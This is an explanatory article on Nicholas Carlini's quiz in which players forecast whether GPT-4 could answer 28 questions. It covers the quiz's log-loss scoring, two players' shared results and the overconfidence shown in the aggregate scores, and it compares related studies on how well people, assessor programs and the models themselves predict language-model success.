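# Nicholas Carlini's GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge

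## What is the challenge, and how does it score a player?

Nicholas Carlini's GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge is an online quiz in which players predict what GPT-4 could and could not do. Carlini, a computer scientist, put it on his personal website in August 2023. GPT-4 is a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text that answers prompts in words or code) that the company OpenAI released in March 2023. For each of the 28 questions, players state how likely GPT-4 was to get it right, rather than answering it themselves, and the site scores those probabilities. Estimating the probability that a particular model will succeed at a particular task is called capability forecasting.

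Carlini researches adversarial machine learning, the study of how attackers can make machine-learning systems fail and whether defences work. He worked at Google DeepMind in 2023 and announced in *Career Update* (2025) that he was leaving for the AI company Anthropic. He was still there in June 2026, according to the programmer Simon Willison's weblog (2026).

GPT-4 was a large improvement over earlier models. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) put its score on a simulated bar exam in the top 10% of test takers, while GPT-3.5 scored in the bottom 10%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, GPT-4 beat existing models in English by a considerable margin. In 24 of 26 other languages, it scored higher on translated versions of the test than any earlier model had in English. But players of the quiz have to guess whether GPT-4 can do a specific task, such as solving one particular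 chess position, and overall scores don't help much with that.

Carlini built the quiz more or less out of irritation. In *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge*, Carlini (2023) complains that many people speak very confidently about what language models can do, or could ever do, but that most of them seem not to know what current models can already do. The quiz gives them a way to find out. He returned to the theme in November 2024 in *You should forecast the future of AI* (Carlini, 2024), writing that many people he speaks with hold very confident opinions about where AI is going and would have been equally confident five years earlier.

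### One round, and the 28 questions

The first question is "What is the capital of France?" The site prints the reference answer, Paris, below it. The player then enters a number between 0 and 1, where 0 means GPT-4 has no chance of answering correctly and 1 means it is certain to. A warning against over-confidence appears next to the box. After the player submits a number, the site shows GPT-4's response, and the player moves on to the next question.

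Players see the reference answer from the start, so their own knowledge of geography or calculus matters less than one might expect. Someone who cannot integrate by parts can still make a sound forecast of whether GPT-4 can. Players also see GPT-4's response after each forecast, so they can revise their view of the model as they go, and later forecasts rest on more evidence than earlier ones.

Carlini's results page, at the end of the challenge, lists all the questions by short names. (The first is listed as "Capital of Paris", evidently a slip.) The questions vary widely. "Integration by parts" is university mathematics, while "Restaurant bill" sounds like everyday arithmetic. Some are puzzles and games, including a chess move, crossword clues and Wordle, a game of finding a hidden word from feedback on earlier guesses. Several call for drawing: a US flag, the word "hello", and another "hello"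 in ASCII art, which builds pictures out of keyboard characters. One concerns Python code in base-64, an encoding that turns data into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols that people cannot read at sight. Another is about prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a text so that a model follows them instead of its user's.

*chatGPT 4o Leaves Ethan Mollick in the Dust* (2025), a blog post, reproduces a passage in which the management scholar Ethan Mollick quotes Carlini's wording of two tic-tac-toe puzzles. They match two names on the list of questions, "Tic-tac-toe best move" and "Tic-tac-toe game". The first shows a half-finished board and asks for O's best next move. The second asks for a complete, working web page on which a person can play tic-tac-toe against the computer. The computer must go first, play perfectly so that it never loses, and announce any winner.

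Most people would find the first puzzle trivial and the second a fair amount of work. In the blog post's position, X already holds both bottom corners, so O must take the square between them or lose on the next turn. Mollick reports that GPT-4 wrote the working web page in one go, then recommended the middle square of the top row for O, which loses. He does not mention the quiz, and the trial may have been his own, so his account does not establish what outcome Carlini recorded for either question. It does show the kind of surprise the questions were meant to produce, because how hard a task was for a person was a poor guide to how hard it was for GPT-4.

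How Carlini obtained and graded the answers is less clear. On the opening page he specifies GPT-4 "immediately at launch" and warns that later models probably behave differently. But he doesn't explain there or on the results page how many times he put each question to the model, what settings he used, or who decided whether an answer was good enough. These details matter little for the capital of France but could matter a good deal for "Turing poem" or "US flag drawing", since somebody had to decide what counts as a correct poem or an acceptable flag.

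The number of attempts also matters, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Suppose GPT-4 solved a question in 70% of attempts and Carlini recorded only one. A player who knew the 70% figure could do no better than to enter 0.7, and would still face a sizeable expected penalty (0.61 on the scale explained in the next paragraphs). Some of what looks like bad forecasting on the results page may therefore just be bad luck, but nobody can work out how much without knowing how Carlini ran the model.

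### The penalty for a forecast

The site scores each forecast by its log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the player gave to what actually happened. If the player enters p, then

- loss = −ln(p) when GPT-4 answers correctly,
- loss = −ln(1 − p) when it does not.

Lower is better, and a perfect score would be zero. Here is what four forecasts cost in each case:

| Probability entered | Loss if GPT-4 is right | Loss if GPT-4 is wrong |
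|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.8 | 0.223 | 1.609 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 4.605 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 6.908 |

The table is symmetrical for forecasts of failure: a player who enters 0.2 pays 0.223 if GPT-4 fails and 1.609 if it succeeds.

Raising a forecast from 0.99 to 0.999 lowers the player's loss by 0.009 when GPT-4 is right and raises it by 2.303 when GPT-4 is wrong, so it helps only players who are wrong less than about once in 250 such forecasts. Few people are that accurate on any subject, let alone on a program they have just started to learn about.

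A penalty this steep may look vindictive, but it has a purpose. Suppose a player honestly believes that GPT-4 has a chance b of success and enters p. The penalty the player should expect is then

E(p) = −b ln(p) − (1 − b) ln(1 − p).

The slope of the expected loss with respect to p is −b/p + (1 − b)/(1 − p), which equals zero only when p = b. The slope is negative below that point and positive above it, so the expected loss is lowest at p = b. A player therefore does best, on average, by entering the probability they believe. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule.

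A player who believes GPT-4 has a 0.8 chance of succeeding has an expected loss of 0.50 if they enter 0.8. Entering 0.99 raises the expected loss to 0.93, which is worse than the 0.69 from entering 0.5, and entering 0.999 raises it to 1.38. If the site instead used a simpler penalty, the distance between forecast and outcome, the penalty for entering 0.8 would be 0.2 when GPT-4 succeeded and 0.8 when it failed. The same player would then do best by entering 1, so the rule would reward the overconfidence that Carlini set out to expose.

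Under log loss, a player who enters 1 and is wrong should receive an infinite penalty, since the logarithm of zero has no finite value, and that single miss would outweigh the other 27 answers. The site seems to prevent this by limiting forecasts to between 0.001 and 0.999. Carlini does not mention a limit, but the losses on one player's results page range from 0.001 to 6.908, the values for a forecast of 0.999 that is right and one that is wrong, and 6.908 appears three times.

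The natural baseline is a player who leaves every forecast at its starting value of 50-50, which scores 0.693 on each question whatever GPT-4 does. The results page gives 0.69 as the score that anyone can guarantee and shows how many people did worse. A mean above 0.69 means that the player's forecasts, at the confidence the player chose, did worse than leaving every question at 50-50 would have.

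### Two players

At the end of the quiz, a player gets a link to share their results. Two results pages that players shared, in copies from March and July 2026, show the scoring in practice. Each lists the player's loss on every question beside the mean loss of other players. The counts and averages below are computed from those losses. They do not require knowing which questions GPT-4 solved, because a loss under 0.693 means the player gave the correct outcome a probability above 50%, and a loss over 0.693 means they gave it a probability below 50%.

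The first example is the July copy, whose address begins 3388d1ab. Carlini's page describes its owner, here called Player A, as "highly over-confident". Player A gave the correct outcome more than a 50% chance on 15 of the 28 questions, slightly better than the 14 expected from coin flips. On ten of those 15, Player A gave the correct outcome the maximum probability, 0.999, and those ten together added 0.01 to the total log loss. Player A was almost as certain on an eleventh, the restaurant bill question.

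Player A was just as certain, but wrong, on three other questions, "Happy Birthday", "Base-64 encoded python" and "US state population". Each added 6.908 to the total loss, and together they make up 60% of it. The mean loss over the whole quiz is 1.23, far worse than the 50-50 baseline, while the mean over the other 25 questions is 0.55, comfortably better than the baseline. If Player A had been right on just one of the three, the overall mean would have been 0.99. A score that depends so much on three answers is a rough measure of what a player knows about GPT-4 and a better measure of how freely they use 0.999. Player A answered with maximum confidence thirteen times and was right ten times, or 77%.

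Counting right and wrong answers also has a weakness, because it ignores how confident each forecast was. Three of Player A's 13 misses were forecasts less than one percentage point from 50%, yet each counts as much as the miss on the "Happy Birthday" question. Log loss seems to treat these three more fairly, adding about 0.70 for each, barely more than for a forecast of exactly 50%.

The March copy, whose address begins fd21d35e, belongs to a more cautious player, Player B, who favored the correct outcome on 14 of 28 questions. Player B's worst miss, on the best move in tic-tac-toe, scored 2.313, equivalent to about 90% confidence in the wrong outcome. Player B's mean score is 0.85, worse than the baseline but much better than Player A's 1.23. Carlini's page still gives Player B the harsher label, "wildly over-confident", and advises that this player should have been "massively" less confident,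 compared with "significantly" for Player A.

| | Player A | Player B |
|---|---|---|
| Leaned the right way | 15 of 28 | 14 of 28 |
| Number right that the player's own probabilities implied | 23 | 21 |
| Largest single loss | 6.908 | 2.313 |
| Mean log loss (baseline 0.69) | 1.23 | 0.85 |
| Label on the results page | highly over-confident | wildly over-confident |

The label and the loss can disagree because the label measures only calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often one is right. Of all the things to which a well-calibrated person gives 80%, about 80% turn out true. Log loss depends on both calibration and how well the person can tell likely cases from unlikely ones. Suppose GPT-4 solves exactly half of a set of questions. Someone who enters 0.5 every time has perfect calibration and a loss of 0.69. Someone who knows enough about GPT-4 to enter 0.9 or 0.1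 every time and favor the correct outcome nine times in ten also has perfect calibration, but a loss of 0.33.

On the results page, a histogram compares the player's calibration with everyone else's. Zero means a perfect match, negative values mean over-confidence, and positive values mean under-confidence. A separate passage gives the percentage of questions the player got right, the mean log loss, the share of players who scored better, and the grade Carlini would give if he were marking on a curve. Two other plots show the probabilities the player gave to the tasks GPT-4 could solve and to those it could not.

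Both players were over-confident. Player A's probabilities implied that the player would lean the right way on about 23 questions, but the player did so on only 15. Player B's implied about 21, and the actual number was 14. Player A has the wider gap by this measure, so Carlini must have ranked the two in some other way, and he gives no formula on the page.

The most useful feedback is an estimate of the rank and grade the player could have earned with better calibration, and it offers a clue to how the challenge may judge overconfidence. The estimate supposes a player who was less confident "without changing your total accuracy at all". One way to do that is to convert each forecast to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and multiply them all by the same fraction. This moves every forecast towards 0.5 without crossing it, so the number of correct leanings stays the same. The fraction that gives the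 lowest loss then measures how overconfident the player was, with a smaller fraction meaning more overconfidence. It is about 0.16 for Player A, which turns a forecast of 0.999 into 0.75, and about 0.10 for Player B, which turns 0.90 into 0.56. Player B's larger correction fits the harsher label, but this is a guess at Carlini's method.

The same calculation reverses the two players' ranking. After the adjustment, Player A's mean falls from 1.23 to 0.63, which is better than the baseline, and Player B's falls from 0.85 to 0.69, which equals the baseline. Both figures are too favorable, because the fractions are known only in hindsight. Player A's adjusted score is better because their confidence was somewhat informative, though badly overstated. It averaged 90% on questions where the leaning was right and 75% where it was wrong. Player B's averages were 75% and 72%, about the same whether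 right or wrong, so the best available correction is to answer close to 50-50 nearly every time.

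## How well did players predict GPT-4?

Players as a group predicted GPT-4 badly by the quiz's own measure. For each question, the results page shows the "average other loss", which is the mean log loss of the other players. In the July 2026 copy, the mean of these 28 averages is 1.40, about twice the 50-50 baseline of 0.69. (This figure and the others below that combine or convert the averages are computed from the two shared results pages.) The average was better than the baseline on only two questions, the capital of France and integration by parts.

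Here are the four questions players predicted best and the four they predicted worst. The last column gives the probability a player would have had to assign to the true outcome to get that question's average loss.

| Question | Average other loss, July 2026 | Equivalent probability for the true outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of France | 0.118 | 89% |
| Integration by parts | 0.558 | 57% |
| Turing poem | 0.719 | 49% |
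| US flag drawing | 0.727 | 48% |
| JavaScript removal | 2.074 | 13% |
| Drawing hello | 2.143 | 12% |
| Tic-tac-toe best move | 2.219 | 11% |
| ASCII hello | 2.394 | 9% |

The questions players predicted best and worst have no obvious theme. Two of the worst four involve drawing the word "hello", but drawing a flag is among the best four. Players did fifth best on programming a whole game of tic-tac-toe (0.834) and second worst on choosing one move in the same game. The scoring penalizes players equally for predicting that GPT-4 would succeed when it failed and for predicting that it would fail when it succeeded, so the averages don't show whether players overestimated or underestimated GPT-4.

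Carlini's averages barely changed between the March and July 2026 copies. Their mean rose from 1.398 to 1.401, and the largest change on any question was a rise of 0.022 for the restaurant bill. The July figures therefore do not depend on a few recent visitors. But Carlini doesn't say how many people played, and the averages may have changed little because the pool is large or because hardly anyone played between March and July.

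### What an average of 1.40 can hide

A mean log loss of 1.40 corresponds to a geometric mean of about 25% for the probabilities assigned to the outcomes that occurred. Small values lower a geometric mean much more than an ordinary mean. For example, the ordinary mean of 0.9 and 0.1 is 0.5, while their geometric mean is 0.3. A loss of 1.40 is worse than chance, since picking each forecast uniformly at random between 0 and 1 would give an expected loss of 1.00.

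It is tempting to conclude that most players were wrong about most questions, but this doesn't follow. Suppose 80% of players give the true outcome a probability of 0.9 and the other 20% give it 0.001. The mean loss is

0.8 × 0.105 + 0.2 × 6.908 = 1.47,

slightly worse than the real figure, although four players in five were right and confident. If someone averaged these players' forecasts into one, the result would be 0.72, with a loss of only 0.33, less than half the baseline. Averaging the forecasts first can never give a higher loss than averaging the losses, because the curve of −ln(p) bends upward. A crowd can therefore forecast well while its members have a dreadful mean score.

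Wrong forecasts could produce an average loss of 1.40 even if they made up only about 11% of the total, provided each gave the correct answer a probability of 0.001, apparently the lowest the site allowed, and all other forecasts were 50-50. Even for ASCII hello, the worst question, about 27% would be enough. The averages therefore don't prove that most players leaned the wrong way on any question. Real forecasts were surely more mixed than this, but a minority with very high losses does seem to account for much of the average loss. Player B, the cautious player in the March copy, leaned the right way on only half the questions but still had a lower loss than the other players' average on 24 of the 28.

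The share of players who did worse than the baseline is missing. Carlini's results page has a sentence that reports it, but a script fills in the number when the page loads, and both stored copies have a blank there. Carlini does not give the figure on the quiz's opening page or in the November 2024 essay on forecasting AI, and no player seems to have published it.

The overall mean is consistent with very different shares of players beating the baseline. If the players who beat it averaged 0.6 and the rest averaged 2.0, the rest would make up 57% of all players. If the rest averaged 3.0, they would make up only 33%. An average near 3.0 is not unrealistic, since a player who enters only 0 or 1 scores about that by getting 12 of the 28 questions wrong.

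### "Only marginally beat random guess"

*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) nonetheless cites Carlini in its survey of related work as evidence that humans "only marginally beat random guess". The paper introduces a benchmark for how predictable language models' successes are.

*PredictaBoard* cites the quiz's first question page, about the capital of France, accessed on 8 September 2024. That page doesn't show any players' results. Someone on the team may have finished the quiz and read the figures at the end, as any player can. A reader who wants to check the claim that way would have to play all 28 questions, and the figures may have changed since September 2024.

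Whether the claim is right depends on what counts as a random guess. On log loss it looks wrong, because the players' average in 2026 was far worse than a constant 50-50 and worse than random numbers. The average may have been lower in 2024, but it could have risen from just under 0.69 to 1.40 only if a great many much worse players had joined since then. On accuracy, the share of forecasts on the correct side of 50%, the claim may well be right. Carlini's table of averages does not include accuracy, but Players A and B got 15 and 14 out of 28, which is at least roughly consistent with the claim.

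Accuracy slightly above half fits easily with a loss far above the baseline. Take a player who leans the right way 55% of the time and always claims to be 95% sure. The mean loss is

0.55 × 0.051 + 0.45 × 2.996 = 1.38,

almost exactly what the quiz's players averaged. Claiming 90% instead brings it down to 1.09, still well above 0.69. At 55% accuracy, a player who is equally sure every time does better than the baseline only by claiming less than 60%. "Marginally beat random guess" may thus be a fair description of which way players leaned, but it is too kind to the probabilities they entered.

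### How much the averages can support

The players were self-selected: they found the quiz on a computer scientist's website, or someone sent them there, and they chose to finish it. They may know more about language models than the public does, and so predict more accurately. It is less clear that they would have a better log loss, because people who know a little more may also be much more confident, and a single wrong forecast made with 0.999 confidence can greatly worsen the average.

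The averages also combine people who faced rather different tasks. Someone who played in August 2023 was forecasting a model released five months earlier, but someone who plays in 2026 has to imagine what a three-year-old model could do, perhaps while using a much stronger one every day. Carlini warns that the quiz is about GPT-4 at launch, but this doesn't help players remember what it could do then. If later players did worse for this reason, part of the loss reflects poor recollection of GPT-4 rather than poor judgement of AI. The close match between March and July isn't evidence either way, since both copies come from the same year.

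Players who repeat the quiz and remember the answers may lower the average loss, while those who enter 0s and 1s as a joke may raise it. The first question gives a rough limit on the number of joke entries. Its average loss is only 0.118, so at most 1.7% of players can have given GPT-4 no chance of naming Paris. If joking players chose 0 or 1 with equal probability on every question, they could make up at most 3.4% of players, and removing them would lower the overall mean only from 1.40 to about 1.33. This check would not detect players who start seriously and later lose patience, or those who enter 1 every time.

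Carlini has not published the individual forecasts, which would let an analyst remove such entries, find the median player and score the crowd's averaged forecast. Every player who finishes the quiz can see the averages, and the two copies agree closely. This confirms only the averages, which very different groups of players could have produced.

Twenty-eight questions are very likely too few to rank two players. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), a test of language models as forecasters of world events, notes that about 30 questions limit statistical power, and that even with 50 a noisier forecaster can win 24% of the time. The small number of questions matters less for the players' overall mean. Based on the variation between question averages, that mean has a standard error of about 0.10, and it is nearly seven standard errors above the baseline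 of 0.69. More questions of the same sort would probably not bring it down to the baseline.

The standard error treats the questions as a random draw from a larger pool of tasks "of the same sort", but they almost certainly weren't drawn at random. At the end of the quiz, Carlini invites players to send in questions that reveal "surprising capabilities or weaknesses" in GPT-4, and says he might use the ones he agrees with. He presumably chose the original 28 by similar criteria.

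The selection of questions matters more than any of the other limits. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who is 90% sure about each of a large number of ordinary tasks would be right about 90% of them, but a quiz could favor the other 10%. If those surprises made up 27% of the quiz, the forecaster would only match the 50-50 baseline. If they made up 59%, the forecaster's mean loss would be 1.40, the same as the real players', despite perfect calibration on ordinary tasks.

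Players had fair warning, both from the note beside the box and from GPT-4's own responses. A player whom the model had surprised several times by the tenth question should have suspected that ordinary expectations didn't apply and moved closer to 50%, but there is little sign that players did. The mean loss is 1.29 for the first 14 questions in Carlini's table and 1.51 for the last 14. If the table follows the order of play, which its first row suggests but does not prove, players got no better as they saw more of GPT-4's responses, though the later questions may just be harder.

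### Over-confidence and the broader claim

There is strong evidence that players as a group were over-confident on these 28 questions. Replacing every forecast with 0.5 would have halved their total loss. That holds however Carlini picked the questions, and even if a minority of players accounted for most of the loss. It does not show that every player was over-confident, or that the same people would be over-confident about tasks at work.

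Carlini's challenge alone doesn't show that people cannot predict AI. That claim needs forecasts about tasks that nobody chose for being surprising, preferably for more than one model. It would also have to be consistent with cases where people forecast fairly well. In *AI forecasting two years in*, a researcher checks earlier predictions, including their own, of AI scores on MMLU, a 57-subject test, and MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The researcher had slightly overestimated progress on MATH and underestimated it on MMLU, but both results fell within the range they expected. Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that pools many people's predictions, did slightly better. Those on Hypermind, another forecasting platform, did notably worse on MMLU, although they had an extra month of information.

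These forecasts were easier in one way, even though they were about future systems rather than a model that already existed. A benchmark score adds up results on thousands of questions, so a forecaster who overestimates the model on some questions and underestimates it on others can still get the total about right. Carlini's players forecast one question at a time, and under log loss an error on the chess move cannot cancel an error on the crossword.

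## Do controlled studies find the same difficulty?

The closest controlled counterpart to Carlini's quiz is a survey in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024). Respondents were recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each respondent read a question and estimated how likely a language model was to answer it correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and revised the estimate. The survey collected 18,972 pairs of estimates. The questions came from 79 tasks, 57 in MMLU and 22 in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection meant to be difficult for language models. The survey didn't name a model, so respondents were forecasting language models in general.

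### Generalising from one answer to the next

In a pilot with randomly paired questions, most estimates did not change. So the researchers trained a program to find pairs likely to change people's minds, and mostly showed respondents those pairs.

People were more likely to revise their expectations after a wrong answer than after a right one. The researchers fitted a statistical model to the responses and ran it on 10,000 random pairs. The average predicted chance of a revision was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. A wrong answer in chemistry was likely to change expectations about a question on metabolism, while a right answer about a television sitcom did not change expectations about arithmetic. Failure on a very easy question about color affected expectations about hard chemistry, but success on it barely affected them.

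This is a sensible way to reason about people, since someone who fails an easy question will probably fail a hard one too. Language models often don't follow this pattern. Llama-2 70B, a 2023 model, correctly worked out an economic quantity but then got a basic arithmetic sum wrong. It also kept track of players swapping positions in a soccer match but then failed an almost identical puzzle. Respondents who saw the first answer in each pair had raised their estimate of the model's chance of getting the second right.

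Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, describe this habit as projecting human difficulty onto AI. In their laboratory experiments, this projection distorted people's beliefs in a predictable direction, because a system that fails at something easy for humans isn't necessarily poor overall. An earlier experiment, reported in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), found that people expected an AI agent's abilities to be correlated even after seeing evidence that they weren't.

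### What the expectations cost

Vafa and colleagues then asked how well such expectations fit eight real language models. They trained BERT (a small language model from 2018) on the survey to model human beliefs, and used it in place of the respondents. The scores below therefore compare language models with modelled beliefs, and no respondent made forecasts about GPT-4 itself.

Let b be the modelled belief that a language model will get a question right, and let y be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Each question scores

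y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

and the researchers divide the average by its highest possible value, so that it lies between 0 and 1. The weight α says how much a wrong answer matters. It corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50% for α = 1 and 99% for α = 99. Here are four of the eight models:

| Threshold for relying on the model | Alpaca (7B) | Llama-2 (70B) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
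|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

Of the eight models, GPT-4 matches modelled human expectations best when mistakes matter little and worst when they matter a great deal. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, because they see a few good answers and then trust the model on questions it gets wrong.

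The reversal is weaker evidence than it looks. At the 99% threshold, the scores of the best and worst models differ by only 0.013, and each score is based on 500 sampled question pairs. The measure also penalizes better models. Suppose one model is right 80% of the time and another 40%, and people give every question a perfectly calibrated probability of 0.8 for the first model and 0.4 for the second. At the 99% threshold, the first model scores 0.22 and the second 0.60. The better model scores far worse even though people aren't over-confident about either one, because at that threshold the score depends almost entirely on the probabilities people gave to questions the model got wrong.

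The 50% row is easier to interpret because a belief of 0.5 on every question would score exactly 0.5. Modelled expectations did somewhat better than that for GPT-4 and somewhat worse for Alpaca. This is close to the quiz result, where Players A and B leaned toward the correct answer about half the time.

### Does difficulty for people predict failure?

If people judge models by human difficulty, their accuracy depends on how well it predicts model performance. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, using 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. One was the March 2023 build of GPT-4, which is the same as the model in Carlini's quiz or very close to it. The questions covered addition, anagrams, the locations of cities, science, and practical tasks such as reformatting a schedule. Participants judged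 how hard the questions were, and the researchers converted those judgements into a difficulty score, the percentage of people expected to fail.

Models did get worse as questions got harder for people, in nearly every combination of model and subject. So a forecaster who knows nothing about language models can do better than chance by judging how hard a question looks. *SciPredict* (2026) found a similar pattern when it tested whether newer models can predict the results of scientific experiments. The models' accuracy fell as human-rated difficulty rose, but it was only weakly related to their own ratings of difficulty and confidence.

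But Zhou and colleagues found that the models made mistakes at almost every level of difficulty, including on easy questions. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty, and did not clearly improve on easy ones. Science was an exception, with GPT-4 almost perfect up to medium difficulty. No LLaMA model reached 60% even at the lowest difficulty level.

This combination hurts a quiz player's score. Suppose a model gets 90% of easy-looking questions right and the player enters 0.999 for each of them. The player's mean loss is 0.69, the same as for answering 50-50 throughout, even though the player favored the correct outcome nine times in ten. Entering 0.9 each time would reduce the loss to 0.33.

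The models in that study are all old now. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues also collected dozens of similar failures by late-2024 models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they present these as anecdotes, which can't show how common the failures were.

### Judging an answer already given

A better-known study, *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), used a different task. Its 301 participants each saw 40 questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and a version of GPT-4o answered short trivia questions.

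The researchers measured how well people told right answers from wrong ones with the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgment scores 1. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60. The models' internal probabilities for their own answers, which participants could not see, scored between 0.75 and 0.78.

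On the multiple-choice questions, people mostly erred by trusting the models too much. Longer explanations raised their confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their confidence fell when the explanation opened with words such as "I am not sure". In simulations, matching this wording to the model's internal probability improved both calibration and AUC.

This result should not be added to the evidence from the quiz, because the two tasks are nearly opposites. A quiz player sees the reference answer and has to guess what GPT-4 will say, which takes knowledge of the model. A participant in this experiment sees what the model said and has to guess whether it is true, which takes knowledge of the subject and some resistance to fluent prose. Anyone given both answers would mostly just have to compare them. Most participants lacked the subject knowledge. When participants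 overruled the model on a multiple-choice question, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those same questions.

Participants in a similar checking study by Zhou and colleagues often accepted wrong answers as correct. The risk of this was reasonably low only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, probably because anyone can check whether an anagram's letters match. Similarly, most people can see whether GPT-4's tic-tac-toe move in Carlini's quiz loses once it is on the board, but this doesn't help them predict the move.

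People's expectations of AI can also be too high before they see any output. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) compared one group's predictions of how long 24 short tasks would take with another group's actual times. People expected AI assistance to save 68.5 seconds on average. It saved 26 seconds on difficult tasks and made no detectable difference on easy ones. Unlike the judgements in Steyvers's experiment, these predictions were forecasts, but they concerned time saved, and a model can answer correctly without saving time.

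### Do machines predict better?

Programs called assessors do almost exactly the quiz's task. Researchers train them to predict whether a given model will answer a given question correctly. In *PredictaBoard*, assessors must do this without using the model's answer. The benchmark pairs each of 41 language models with 12 simple assessors, trained on the wording of questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and on records of which questions the model got right.

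Most of the 492 pairs performed close to chance, and only a few did better, with an AUC near 0.7. Performance fell further when the researchers tested the assessors on BIG-Bench Hard, which was not used in training. Thousands of graded examples were evidently not enough to make these models predictable from the wording of a question, so the quiz's players were attempting a task that simple programs also do badly.

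Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, did much better. They had a language model rate 16,108 questions on 18 scales, such as how much logical reasoning a question needs, how much knowledge of social science, and how unusual it is. A nineteenth rating recorded how hard the answer would be to guess. From these numbers alone, an assessor predicted the successes of 15 language models. The averages below give more weight to the more accurate models:

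| Questions the assessor had to predict | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Same tasks as in training | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.04 |

The calibration error is the average gap between the stated probability and the share of answers that were right. An error of 0.01 means the assessor was off by about one percentage point, far less than players of the quiz were.

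Part of the improvement over *PredictaBoard* probably comes from the questions. The newer study pooled 20 benchmarks, from easy to very hard, and an assessor can do well on such a mixture largely by recognising which kind of question it has. The study's cruder assessor, which used only a numerical summary of the words, reached 0.81 on familiar tasks, although similar assessors had been near chance on MMLU-Pro. On new tasks it dropped to 0.74, while the assessor with the scales held at 0.81. That gap is better evidence that the scales themselves help than the improvement over *PredictaBoard* is.

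For the same reason, the gap between the assessors' 0.84 and the 0.59 of Steyvers's participants doesn't show that machines do better than people. The questions were different, and the people were judging finished answers. The assessors had also trained on thousands of results from the model they were predicting, whereas a quiz player has seen at most 27 of GPT-4's responses by the last question.

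Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked language models for the probability that they would solve each of 1,140 Python programming tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at telling which tasks they would solve. More capable models were generally no better at this, except in the Claude family, where overconfidence fell steadily as capability rose. The newest models tested were from late 2025. The researchers had to switch off step-by-step reasoning because a reasoning model could have solved the task before giving its forecast.

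Asking a model how well it will do on a whole type of task isn't much better. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that models' ratings of their own skill were comparatively unreliable and that their performance varied widely even between tasks built on the same data.

Barkan and colleagues had no human forecasters to compare with. They cite an experiment by Cash and colleagues in which people and models each predicted their own success on tasks involving trivia and hand-drawn pictures. The models' predictions were usually at least as accurate as the people's. Neither study shows whether a person or an assessor would do better on Carlini's 28 questions.

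### Questions, feedback and incentives

Carlini's players and the participants in these studies were all poor at predicting which answers would be right, and where researchers measured calibration, they mostly found overconfidence. The studies are most useful as a check on Carlini's choice of questions, because surprising ones may have inflated his players' losses. Vafa and colleagues scored modelled human beliefs on questions drawn at random from standard benchmarks, and those beliefs still matched the language models' performance only loosely. Steyvers and colleagues didn't look for surprising questions either, but they spread their questions across levels of model confidence, which brought in more doubtful cases than an ordinary sample would have. GPT-3.5 answered only 55% of the questions correctly, so some of the participants' excess trust may come from the sampling.

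The quiz gives its players more feedback than either study gave its participants. Players see GPT-4's response after every forecast, while Vafa's respondents saw a single answer to another question, and Steyvers's procedure had no step that told people whether the model had been right. Feedback had mixed effects in a second experiment by Barkan and colleagues, in which models received nine offers of paid programming work in a row. They earned a dollar for each success and lost one for each failure, and half the tasks were within their ability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to turn down about half the offers, and its profits rose, although it became no better at telling which tasks it could do. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and roughly broke even.

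People may not learn much about a model just from using it. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026), participants predicted how a chatbot would behave from its written instructions, and their errors grew after they talked to it for ten minutes. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), 162 people worked with GPT and Claude models, sometimes under a label that overstated or understated the model's ability. Their ratings reflected their expectations more than the model's performance. Neither study had participants predict, question by question, whether a model would be correct.

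Incentives also differ. Vafa and colleagues paid a flat $2.50, and Steyvers and colleagues paid $5 or $8, with no mention of a bonus for accuracy, so careless answers would have earned as much as careful ones. Carlini pays nothing, but he scores every forecast with a rule that rewards honest probabilities, and he grades the result. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, came closer to real stakes. Their 577 participants saw an AI diagram-drawing tool fail 10%, 30% or 50% of the time, then bid to use it under rules that made it worthwhile to bid honestly. More errors led to less use. But a bid measures how much someone values the tool, and a person can value it correctly without knowing which diagrams it will get wrong.

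## How has the challenge been used, and what can it teach a forecaster?

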